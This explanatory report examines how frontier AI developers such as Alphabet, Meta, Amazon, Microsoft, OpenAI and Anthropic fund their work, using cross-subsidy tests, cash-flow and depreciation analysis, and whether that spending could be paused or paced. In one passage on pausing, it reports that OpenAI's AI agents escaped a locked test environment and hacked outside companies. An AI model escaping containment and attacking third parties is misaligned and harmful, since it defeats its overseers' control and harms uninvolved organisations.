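# Frontier AI Paid For by Other Businesses, and Whether Its Development Can Be Slowed

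## How frontier AI is paid for and what slowing down would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies do most of that work, and they fund it in different ways. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can draw on large profits from advertising and other businesses that predate their AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have no such businesses and rely on payments from AI customers and money from investors.

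A company that spends more on a product than the product earns usually has to cut back eventually, even if nobody orders it to. A company with large profits from other businesses can delay this, perhaps for many years. If an AI developer doesn't need its models to cover their costs, what could make it slow down? Answering that requires some accounting, because it is harder than it sounds to tell whether a model covers its costs. It also requires being clear about what "slow down" means, since people use it for anything from a few weeks without a training run to an international treaty.

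### Profit and cash

Take an invented company, Lantern, which sells advertising on its search engine and has begun to build AI models. In one year advertising brings in $100 million and costs $50 million to run. AI brings in $10 million and costs $15 million in salaries and electricity. Lantern also buys $60 million of servers for its AI work. (Taxes and interest are left out.)

The servers are capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets. In AI, these are mainly chips, buildings and power supply. About 60% of Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for 2026 is for servers and the rest is for data centres and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). Accountants spread the $60 million for Lantern's servers over the five years the servers will work, and the yearly charge of $12 million is called depreciation. Lantern's first-year profit is therefore 110 − 65 − 12, or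 $33 million.

Lantern's cash flow differs from its profit. *Anatomy of a statement of cash flows*, a guide by staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC, divides cash flows into operations, investment and financing. Starting from profit, accountants add back depreciation because it uses no cash, which gives Lantern an operating cash flow of $45 million. Buying the servers counts as investment. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, and Lantern's is minus $15 million. Although Lantern made a profit, it must cover this shortfall by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet was in the same position in the third quarter of 2026, with a profit of $26.2 billion and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, as Rijo reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026).

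Now let Lantern buy another $60 million of servers every year while nothing else changes.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cash flow | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Capital expenditure | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Free cash flow | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Depreciation | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| Profit | 33 | 21 | 9 | −3 | −15 |

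When a company buys servers, the full cost reduces its free cash flow immediately but reduces its profit gradually over five years. Profit therefore makes a company look stronger than it is when its capital expenditure is rising fast, and free cash flow is usually the better first measure of whether it can afford to keep going. But free cash flow can also mislead, because it counts the whole cost of a server upfront even though the server will earn money for five years.

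### When one business subsidises another

Lantern's AI plainly loses money, but how much its advertising has to cover depends on which costs belong to the AI. The economist Gerald Faulhaber gave the standard test in a 1975 article on pricing in public enterprises. An activity's incremental cost is the amount the company would save by dropping it, and the activity is subsidized if it earns less than that. Lantern's AI adds $15 million of running costs and $12 million of server depreciation, and earns $10 million, so it falls $17 million short. If half of the servers also rank advertisements, and Lantern would have bought that half anyway, the AI adds only $21 million of costs and the shortfall drops to $11 million. The chief executive's salary doesn't count, since Lantern would pay it with or without AI.

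A companion test looks for the payer. It compares the revenue of the other activity with its stand-alone cost, meaning what that activity would cost if the company did nothing else. The ACCC's *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*, from the Australian competition regulator, puts the division of labour simply: the incremental-cost test identifies who receives a cross-subsidy and the stand-alone-cost test identifies its source. Write R for revenue and C for cost. Lantern's AI is a recipient if

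R(AI) < C(advertising and AI together) − C(advertising alone),

and its advertising is a source if

R(advertising) > C(advertising alone).

Each condition implies the other in a company that exactly breaks even, because advertising must cover whatever AI does not. One can hold without the other if the company makes a profit or a loss. *Funding Universal Services* (Haller, Jaag and Trinkner, 2019) explains that the European Commission required both conditions in its 2001 decision on the German postal company Deutsche Post. Lantern meets both, since its advertising earns $100 million and would cost $50 million on its own. It therefore has a cross-subsidy in the full sense, in which profits from one activity pay for another whose revenue does not cover the cost it adds.

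Regulators used these tests on firms such as postal operators, whose books they could inspect. Even there, Faulhaber complained in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* (2005), people often misunderstood and misapplied them. AI adds a difficulty because it can protect revenue from a firm's other services. Suppose Lantern would lose $30 million of advertising to a rival if its search engine had no AI answers. Judged by its own revenue, AI still fails the test. But by dropping it, Lantern would save $27 million and lose $40 million in revenue, including the advertising. Lantern is therefore better off keeping it, and would be even if it gave the models away. Haller and colleagues note that the test properly applies to groups of services as well as to single ones. That helps a little, but an outsider still can't use it to work out how much advertising the AI is protecting.

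A shortfall in one year may also just be investment ahead of revenue. Lantern's first batch of servers costs $135 million in total over its five-year life if running costs hold steady at $15 million a year. If AI revenue is $10 million in the first year, $30 million in the second and $50 million in each of the last three, it totals $190 million and AI has paid for itself. If revenue stays at $10 million a year, it totals $50 million and advertising has covered the rest. The first-year accounts are identical in both cases. Calling a developer's AI work subsidised is therefore a forecast, which the accounts alone cannot prove.

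Investor funding differs from a cross-subsidy. Suppose Lantern's AI unit were a separate company, Beacon, with the same revenue, running costs and servers. It would need $65 million from outside in its first year. Its revenue would still fall short of its costs, but it would have no second business with a surplus to cover the gap. Investors would be buying a share of the profits they hope for later, and they could decline to buy more the next year. Lantern's managers, by contrast, can move advertising profits into AI without asking anyone for new money, at least until those profits run out.

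The hardest arrangement to classify is one in which a supplier invests in its own customer. A cloud company might put $10 million into an AI developer in return for shares, and the developer might then spend $8 million of it on renting the cloud company's servers. The supplier records $8 million of revenue and records the shares as an asset, not an expense. If the shares are worth $10 million and the rent covers the cost of the service, the supplier has not subsidised the developer. If the shares are worth only $4 million, it has in effect given away $6 million. Alphabet, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and owns part of it. 정 (2026) reported for a Korean news site, in *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*, that losses on the value of Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX lowered its earnings per share in the third quarter of 2026. Profits from search can therefore reach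 a company that has no search engine, but as payment for shares.

### Kinds of developer

A diversified developer is a company that builds frontier AI and has large profits from businesses other than AI. Alphabet and Meta are the clearest cases. Their capital expenditure is not all spending on frontier AI, since the same chips are also used to serve cloud customers and to select the advertisements and posts people see. The research organisation Epoch AI tried to separate these uses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It estimated that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and guessed that Google DeepMind, the division that builds its frontier models, used slightly under half of that. It was unsure whether DeepMind had more computing power available than OpenAI. These estimates are rough, and Meta in particular has since shifted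 towards frontier work, but they suggest that the richer parent company may not always have the bigger AI effort.

OpenAI and Anthropic are stand-alone developers, meaning AI is their main business and they rely on AI revenue and outside investors. They rent most of their computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three companies, along with Meta and the software company Oracle, are known as hyperscalers because they run computing centres on the largest scale. A hyperscaler is not necessarily a leading AI developer. Epoch AI could not say how large Amazon's and Microsoft's own frontier efforts were.

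Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, fits neither description, and "mixed" is probably the best label for its funding. It is now part of SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. SpaceX's AI segment, called "Super Intelligence", covers Grok, the social network X, and computing power leased to Anthropic and Google, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). The segment can draw on profits from SpaceX's other businesses, chiefly the satellite internet service Starlink, and on rent from direct competitors, which means that Anthropic, a stand-alone developer, is helping to pay for a rival's servers. Neither source comes close to covering the segment's spending. Its capital expenditure was more than twice its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, by the figures in EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts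 $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), and Starlink's operating income would have filled only part of the gap.

### Pausing, pacing and who is bound

A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models. Customers can keep using existing models, so revenue continues. Servers already bought also continue to depreciate. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without stopping. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He says it means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and giving outside evaluators the chance to confirm it.

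One firm can do either alone. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Its competitors did not have to pause theirs. A common rule, by contrast, limits every leading developer at once, whether it comes from a law, a treaty or an agreement among the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories did not ask for a pause now, but asked the US government to support work on the tools for pacing everyone.

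How a pause would affect Lantern and Beacon depends on whether their competitors must pause too. Suppose each company paused alone for a year and bought no servers. Lantern's free cash flow would rise from minus $15 million to plus $45 million, and Beacon's need for outside money would fall from $65 million to $5 million. But both would risk losing later revenue as customers left for a competitor that kept training. Lantern could support itself with advertising revenue in the meantime, while Beacon would still need $5 million from investors who bought their shares in the hope of fast growth. Under a common rule, no competitor would pull ahead during the year, and much of the expected loss would disappear for both companies, though Beacon's investors might still dislike the delay.

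AI development can also slow down without anyone adopting a rule or showing restraint. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts a general decline in funding as one form of slowing, along with shifting effort away from riskier work and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. She also objects to the habit of treating economic pressure as unlimited, which makes any obstacle short of a total ban look worthless. Her caution seems right to me here, because the money behind frontier AI is very large but finite, and it comes from particular people who can change their minds.

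They disagree about who those people are. One view is that profits from other businesses make slowing harder, because a diversified developer can keep paying for models that lose money long after a company without such profits would have had to cut back. Another is that stand-alone developers are harder to stop, because they have no other business to fall back on and must keep advancing to retain their customers and investors. The third is that investors have the power to slow development in either case, because even the diversified developers have begun to spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

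## What company accounts show about who pays

Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than their businesses brought in during the third quarter of 2026. Amazon did the same over the twelve months to September. Microsoft still had cash left over, although its capital expenditure was nearly as large as Alphabet's.

| $ billion, quarter to September 2026 | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue | Cloud operating profit |
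| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 30.7 | 11.1 |
| Amazon | 75.9 | −42.4 (twelve months) | 46.0 | 17.8 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | no cloud business | no cloud business |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | positive | 33.2 (Azure only) | not reported separately |

The capital expenditure figures aren't perfectly comparable, because Meta's includes repayments on some leased equipment and Microsoft's includes new leases. None of the four figures covers AI alone.

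Alphabet's operating cash flow was $42.3 billion. Rijo's breakdown of the cash flow statement suggests that data centres were not the only cause of the shortfall. Changes in working capital, meaning items such as unpaid customer bills and unsold stock, used $17.4 billion. Without them, free cash flow would have been positive, at $8.4 billion. Inventory alone took $11 billion over the first nine months of the year. Alphabet didn't explain the build-up, but it now sells computer systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, so some of that stock is probably waiting for buyers. Its spending is still climbing fast. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, gives planned capital expenditure of about $200 billion for 2026 and $300 billion for 2027.

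Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion over twelve months, and its negative free cash flow implies net spending of about $211 billion. It spent $75.9 billion of that in the third quarter, according to 鲍 (2026) in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the plan also covers robots and satellites.

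In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's operating cash flow was $32.8 billion, about $2 billion less than its capital expenditure (杨, 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*). Meta also had more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), enough to cover the same shortfall every quarter for nearly ten years. The shortfall will probably grow, since Meta expects to keep increasing its investment, but the company is plainly not about to run out of money.

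### Applying the subsidy test

On Faulhaber's test, an activity receives a subsidy if it earns less than the company would save by dropping it. At Alphabet, the likely payer is Google Services, the segment that contains Search and YouTube, which made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the quarter. It is hard to tell whether any of that profit subsidized AI, because Alphabet has no AI segment.

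Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells access to AI models, is the closest thing to a separate AI business in Alphabet's accounts. Its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), but that profit leaves out much of the cost of developing the models. Google Services and Google Cloud together made $50.3 billion in operating profit, while Alphabet as a whole made $40.6 billion. The $9.7 billion difference consists of losses on experimental businesses, such as self-driving cars, and group-level costs, which include shared AI research such as the development of Alphabet's general models.

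If Google Cloud had borne the whole $9.7 billion, it would still have made a profit of $1.4 billion. This is a harsh assumption, since search also uses the models and self-driving cars have nothing to do with cloud computing. So on Alphabet's reported costs, its cloud business could probably have paid for most of its frontier research without help from advertising. That supports the investment view surprisingly well, with two qualifications. Google Cloud also sells ordinary storage and office software, which might be subsidising its AI. And Alphabet's reported costs included only $8.4 billion of depreciation in a quarter when it spent $51.4 billion on new assets.

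AI could increase or reduce advertising revenue. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years. But *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's quarterly filing that paid clicks on Google's own sites rose 8% in the quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months. AI answers may be keeping users who would otherwise leave for a chatbot, answering questions that used to lead to a click on an ad, or both. Alphabet doesn't publish separate revenue figures for searches with and without AI answers.

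Meta's AI has very little revenue of its own. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of the company's $64.6 billion in third-quarter revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Meta reports two segments, one for its apps and one for virtual and augmented reality, and spreads AI across both. The apps earned about $1.1 billion from everything except advertising, so direct sales of AI through them can't have exceeded that. Meta spent $20.1 billion on research and development of all kinds.

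Meta's AI therefore fails the test on its direct revenue. It might still pass, but only by increasing advertising revenue. That revenue was $13 billion higher than a year earlier, and Meta was both showing more advertisements and charging more for each. Over the same year, research and development and the cost of running its services together rose by about $9.1 billion, according to figures in Who Reports Today's *Meta Platforms (META) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026). AI covered the growth in those costs if it caused all of the advertising growth, but not if it caused only half. Better ranking of posts and advertisements may well account for a lot of the growth, but that is different AI work from training a frontier model, and Meta doesn't report the cost of either separately.

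Microsoft recently disclosed the revenue of Azure, its cloud platform, in dollars for the first time, as 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reported. That revenue grew 48% to $33.2 billion. But Microsoft also began to disclose less about its segments, combining three into two. The larger one, "Agents and Infra", includes Azure, Microsoft 365 office software and server licences. Investors can't see how much profit Azure made or how much of what customers pay for Microsoft 365 is for AI.

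In remarks quoted in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company allocates chips first to its own products, such as the Copilot assistants, then to its research, and gives Azure the remainder. She added that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the graphics processors that came online in the previous two quarters.

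This matters for the subsidy test because booked costs understate what a hyperscaler's own AI costs it when customers are waiting for computing power. If Microsoft trains a model on a chip that costs $10,000 a year in depreciation and electricity, its accounts record a cost of $10,000. But if a cloud customer would have rented that chip for $15,000 a year, Microsoft has given up $15,000. Meta has no cloud customers to turn away, so it doesn't bear this cost.

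The results of SpaceX's AI segment don't show the profit or loss on Grok either, because they also include X and rented-out computing power. China's biggest internet companies are diversified developers too. Alibaba can fund its Qwen models from online shopping and cloud computing, Tencent can fund its models from games and advertising, and ByteDance can use advertising on its video apps. The Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai have no comparable older business. Amazon now sells models from both through its cloud.

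### The case that cloud sales are repaying the investment

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, argues that his company is investing early in a growing business. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, earned revenue at an annual rate of $184 billion in the third quarter, and he expects it to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Reportedly, AWS had $578 billion of unfulfilled signed orders, and Jassy said customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it.

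Two years of growth at 40% would take AWS's annual revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion. If its operating margin stayed at the third quarter's 38.6%, annual operating profit would rise by $68 billion, from about $71 billion to $139 billion. If Amazon spent $220 billion a year to get there, or $440 billion over the two years, the extra profit would be a return of about 15% a year before tax, which most companies would be happy with.

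The estimate could be too high or too low. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, which would lower the return, but some of the $440 billion would go to warehouses and satellites, so the return on the AWS portion would be higher. The largest assumption is that demand keeps growing this fast. But the orders are real contracts, and Alphabet and Microsoft report similar amounts. Rijo put Alphabet's backlog at $567.7 billion, and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* gives $677 billion for its commercial contracts. These totals include ordinary software and cloud services as well as AI.

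On this evidence, only part of the hyperscalers' spending is a subsidy from their older businesses. Amazon and Alphabet are using profits from elsewhere to build cloud capacity sooner than cloud revenue alone would allow, but customers have already agreed to pay for much of it. The case is weaker for Meta, which must recover its spending through advertising or through AI products that have yet to earn much.

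### How long the chips last

Every profit figure above depends on how long a chip stays useful. If a company buys chips for $100 billion and spreads the cost over six years, it records $16.7 billion a year. If the chips last only three years, the true cost is $33.3 billion a year. The effect builds up when the company keeps buying, as the table below shows for purchases of $100 billion every year.

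| Annual depreciation, $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-year life | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Three-year life | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Difference | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 |

Overestimating how long equipment will last raises reported profit most in the third year and not at all from the sixth. The effect would last longer if purchases were growing. Free cash flow is the same whichever lifetime the company assumes.

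Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, thinks the true useful life of AI chips is one to three years. In *Lifespan of AI Chips* (2025), he cites an unnamed Google architect who said that processors running at 60–70% of capacity last one or two years, three at most. He also argues that chips become obsolete before they break. Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times faster than the H100, which came out two years earlier, so a company still using the H100 pays far more for each answer its models produce.

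The evidence that chips physically fail early is thin and rests largely on one anonymous estimate. Obsolescence is a better argument, but a chip can be much worse than the newest one and still be worth running. Stratechery gives the example of a factory that cost $1,000 and makes widgets for $10 each. Its owner will keep it open as long as widgets sell for more than $10, even if the sales never recover the $1,000. Electricity for an AI chip costs a small fraction of the purchase price, so an old chip can earn money as long as it rents for more than its running costs. Customers are now short of computing power and will rent almost anything. If supply catches up, rents on old chips could fall quickly, and a six-year life would start to look too long.

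A three-year server life would change the conclusions about both Alphabet and Amazon. Alphabet's capital expenditure was about $160 billion over the twelve months to September. If servers made up 60% of that, the share the company plans for 2026, their depreciation will add $4 billion a quarter to costs over six years, or $8 billion a quarter over three. The extra $4 billion is more than the $1.4 billion Google Cloud had left after covering all of Alphabet's unallocated costs, though advertising would bear some of it. Kshirsagar's work gives Amazon's current practice as five years. With the same 60% share, a three-year life would raise depreciation on two years of purchases by about $35 billion a year and cut the return from 15% to about 7.5%. AWS would still be profitable, but at that return Amazon might reasonably have preferred to spend the $440 billion on something else.

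Microsoft's figures suggest the question is becoming more important. Short-lived assets such as processors rose from half of its capital expenditure a year earlier to about 75% in the latest quarter. Buildings last for decades, so a company that shifts its spending from buildings to chips will have to replace more of what it buys, and sooner.

Kshirsagar and his colleague Felix Chen went on to estimate what all this means for the industry. Their draft, *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), starts from a forecast by the consultancy Bain & Company that AI firms will be $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need in 2030. Kshirsagar and Chen put the shortfall at more than $1.5 trillion. They assume that

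- firms spend $250–300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2030
- half of this buys hardware that lasts three years, which adds $40–50 billion a year in replacement costs
- investors require a return of 15–20% on capital
- AI applications earn $200–300 billion.

From these assumptions they calculate that firms need revenue of about $1.7–2.3 trillion.

The calculation gets its upper figure by dividing $350 billion of annual capital costs by 15%, which wrongly treats a required return on capital as the share of revenue available to pay for capital. If firms could put 30% of their revenue towards these costs, they would need about $1.2 trillion in revenue. The same division produces a gap of roughly $1–1.8 trillion from the original $250–300 billion, before any adjustment for chip life. The shorter life adds only $200–330 billion, so most of the increase from $800 billion to $1.5 trillion does not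 come from depreciation.

Two of the draft's other assumptions no longer hold. Amazon and Alphabet alone plan to spend about $420 billion in 2026, well above the draft's figure for 2030, so they will need more revenue than Kshirsagar and Chen supposed. Kshirsagar and Chen also expected model capabilities to level off, leaving developers to compete on price and convenience. Instead, capabilities kept improving, and cloud revenue has been growing faster. The $1.5 trillion figure is therefore not a good forecast, but the narrower warning, that reported profits are too high if chips last three years, doesn't depend on that figure.

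### Investments that come back as cloud sales

Some of the cloud companies' largest customers are AI developers they partly own. If a developer pays for cloud services with money its provider invested in it, the provider's cloud revenue is weaker evidence that AI earns enough to cover its costs.

Kshirsagar put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at about $13 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $4 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2 billion. These are early figures, from October 2025, and Amazon has since taken a stake in OpenAI too. Amazon rents computing capacity to both developers through AWS and sells their models to other businesses through an AWS service called Bedrock, so AWS receives money from the developers and from outside customers. Amazon signed new AWS agreements with OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, and large companies' spending on Bedrock rose almost sevenfold in a year.

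Once a developer pools its cloud supplier's investment with its other money, no fact determines how much of that investment returns to the supplier as rent. Suppose a developer receives $10 billion from its supplier, $20 billion from other investors and $30 billion from customers, then pays the supplier $25 billion in rent. If the rent is drawn proportionally from each source, about $4.2 billion of the supplier's money has come back. But one could also say that the developer paid the rent entirely from customer revenue, or that all $10 billion returned. It is more useful to ask whether the developer could still pay the rent if the supplier stopped investing. In this example it could, using the $50 billion from other investors and customers.

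Kshirsagar compares these arrangements with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent their customers the money to buy equipment. Lucent, one of the largest, offered $8.1 billion of such finance, equal to 24% of its revenue, and later wrote off $3.5 billion of loans. He calculated that the chipmaker Nvidia's investments in its customers and commitments to them came to $110 billion, or 67% of a year's revenue. The comparison is a little unfair to Nvidia, because most of the $110 billion was a promise to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI rather than money already lent. But it shows how quickly a supplier's revenue can become tied to its customers' finances.

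The stakes also distort reported profit. Alphabet recorded a gain of $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on shares in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic, followed by a loss of $8.7 billion in the third, according to 凤凰网科技's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). The second-quarter gain was more than twice Alphabet's operating profit for that quarter. Amazon's profit in the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI reduced its profit by $3.1 billion in the same quarter and increased it by $0.2 billion a year later. These are mostly changes in the shares' paper value. Alphabet can't spend its gain on Anthropic unless it sells some of the shares or borrows against them.

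Alphabet also supports other companies' data centres and power equipment with backstops and guarantees, which are not included in its capital expenditure. Rijo found $98.5 billion of them in Alphabet's filing. Under a data centre guarantee, Alphabet must pay only if the tenant stops paying. The owner can therefore build for a tenant whose own finances might not have been good enough.

Alphabet's own commitments are larger. It has agreed to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity, video rights and other things over the coming years, and to take on $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not yet started. The purchases alone equal about five years of its operating cash flow at the current rate. Unless the contracts let it cancel or delay, as some may, Alphabet would have to keep paying for computing power even if it decided to train fewer models.

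## The case that outside profits make slowing harder

Alphabet and Meta can keep building AI models that lose money because their other businesses can cover the losses. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, stressed this advantage in a *New York Times* essay in January 2026. In the text that Low (2026) reposted, he argued that Google, Meta and Microsoft earn enough from "legacy businesses" to pay for AI projects costing hundreds of billions of dollars between them. OpenAI has no such businesses, and Mallaby predicted that it could run out of money within 18 months, according to Futurism. *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), a Guardian article, describes the same profits as a "financial cushion" for companies pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

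Neither piece is about a pause. The idea that these companies will be hard to slow because they can afford to continue is an inference from the economics. Their managers might still decide to stop, so the argument also needs a reason why they wouldn't.

### When AI sales disappoint

Suppose a stand-alone developer earns $40 billion a year and spends $50 billion, so it needs $10 billion from investors. If its revenue halves and its spending stays the same, it must raise $30 billion, three times as much, from investors who have just seen its revenue fall.

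Suppose a diversified developer has an operating cash flow of $160 billion, $20 billion of it from AI. If AI's contribution halves, the company loses $10 billion, or about 6% of its cash flow. Even if that contribution disappears, the company loses only 12.5%.

This comparison makes real diversified developers look slightly better off than they are, since they no longer have much cash to spare. If the company in the example was already spending the whole $160 billion, it would have to raise the missing $10 billion too. But that is a modest sum for a company of this size. Rijo reports that in the third quarter of 2026, when Alphabet spent more cash than it took in, it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. People who buy those notes can expect search profits to repay them even if AI earns less than hoped.

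Low profits on AI haven't stopped the spending so far. Ma (2026) reports in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* that the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing AI sceptic, wrote in June 2026 that AI companies faced price wars, low or negative margins and high operating costs. Marcus expects that the companies eventually won't be able to continue this way. A company with large advertising profits could presumably continue for longer.

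How Alphabet allocates its own chips is better evidence that immediate sales don't govern its frontier work. On its July 2026 earnings call, managers said that computing power goes first to developing AGI and then to Search, YouTube and Cloud, according to the summary in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Microsoft, by contrast, serves its own products before its researchers. A stand-alone developer can also put research first, but every chip it diverts from customers reduces the revenue it needs to pay for chips. The Decoder concluded from the same call that a frontier model probably matters more to Google for the AGI race than for everyday uses, where the cheaper Flash models are in heavy demand.

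Diversified developers might also force other developers to spend more. *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, argues that if such companies can put $100 billion into training, OpenAI and Anthropic must spend on a similar scale to stay competitive. But the same article reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and $65 billion in 2027. According to The Decoder, Google was training a larger model in July 2026 to catch up with its frontier rivals. So companies without outside profits have set the pace at least some of the time.

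### Managers with cash to spare

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) gives the standard economic reason to expect rich companies to overspend. It argues that managers tend to expand a company beyond the size that is best for its shareholders, because growth gives them more resources to control and tends to raise their pay. Investors can examine and reject their plans when they need new capital, but managers avoid that scrutiny when they use the company's own cash.

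Jensen used "free cash flow" more narrowly than accountants do, to mean the cash left after a company has funded every project whose future returns, discounted at the rate investors require, exceed its cost. A company with an operating cash flow of $100 billion and $70 billion of worthwhile projects has $30 billion of free cash flow in Jensen's sense, which it should pay out to shareholders. If its managers invest the whole $100 billion, its accounts show free cash flow of zero, even though they spent $30 billion on projects that aren't worth the money. The negative free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta therefore doesn't show that Jensen's theory has stopped applying to them.

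Much of Jensen's evidence came from oil. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and in 1984 the ten largest oil companies still had cash flows of $48.5 billion. By then the industry had too much capacity and should have been shrinking, but the companies kept exploring. Estimates of the value they found ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about, including the office equipment maker Vydec (bought by Exxon) and the retailer Marcor (bought by Mobil). Jensen counted these purchases among the least successful of the decade.

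The Persian Gulf crisis of 1990 provided a cleaner test, because a brief jump in oil prices gave producers a one-off sum of cash without giving them better projects to spend it on. Harford and Haushalter (1998), in *The Allocation of Free Cash Flow*, found that most producers used the cash to expand. Companies whose managers owned more of the stock put less into expansion, as Jensen would have predicted. But the differences between companies were also partly due to the cost of raising outside money, not just managers' self-interest.

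The ownership finding's implications for Meta are unclear. Mark Zuckerberg has a large stake in the company and would lose a great deal by wasting its money. But he also controls it, so shareholders can't replace him or sell Meta to someone who would spend less. In the oil industry, takeovers and the threat of them finally forced companies to cut back. Phillips notes that Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

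Jensen's theory predicts waste only where good projects have run out, and AI may still have good ones. Jensen made an exception for fast-growing companies with large, highly profitable projects and no spare cash, because they must regularly raise money from the financial markets. Amazon's cloud division might qualify. If it earns the 15% a year estimated earlier, outside investors would probably have paid for the same data centres, so Amazon's retail profits would make little difference to how many it builds. Outside profits speed up AI only if they pay for projects that investors would have refused, delayed or charged more to fund.

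### What oil companies did when prices fell

It is hard to test whether profits from one business pay for investment in another, because a company's businesses often do well or badly together. The collapse of oil prices in 1986 made a test possible because it reduced oil companies' income without giving their unrelated businesses any obvious reason to invest less. In *Cash Flow and Investment*, Lamont (1997) compared the capital expenditure of 39 non-oil units, belonging to 26 companies with large oil businesses, with the median in their industries.

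The units' investment fell by an average of 1.46% of sales, or $14.6 million for a unit with sales of $1 billion. They cut significantly more than was typical in their industries, and the cuts were concentrated in units that, by Lamont's measure, the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985. This is about the closest the older evidence comes to supporting the view that advertising profits keep AI spending high, because money from one business was supporting investment in another, and that investment fell when the money fell.

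Calvin Schnure, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, disputed the result almost immediately. If a shortage of cash had forced a company to cut back in 1986, its cash flow should have fallen by more than its investment. Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, checked this for each of the 26 companies:

- Six had more cash flow than the year before and cut investment anyway. DuPont's cash flow rose by over $750 million, yet it cut capital expenditure by $309 million.
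- One invested more even though its cash flow had fallen.
- Seven cut investment by far more than their cash flow had fallen.
- Twelve cut investment by less than the fall in cash flow, which is the only pattern that fits a new shortage of cash.

Most of the twelve weren't short of money either. The 26 companies together held $31.5 billion in cash and securities, over 25% more than a year earlier. More than half of them bought back their own shares in 1986, and twelve sold bonds to the public. Schnure thought it more likely that they had cut investment because their opportunities had got worse.

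Schnure also doubted that the non-oil units had depended on subsidies. In 1985, only five of the 39 (13%) invested more than they earned before tax, compared with 69% of companies in the same industries. Units with richer oil parents invested more that year, but Lamont found no such relationship in 1986. Schnure argued that if oil money was paying for the investment, the companies with the least oil money should have invested least in 1986 too.

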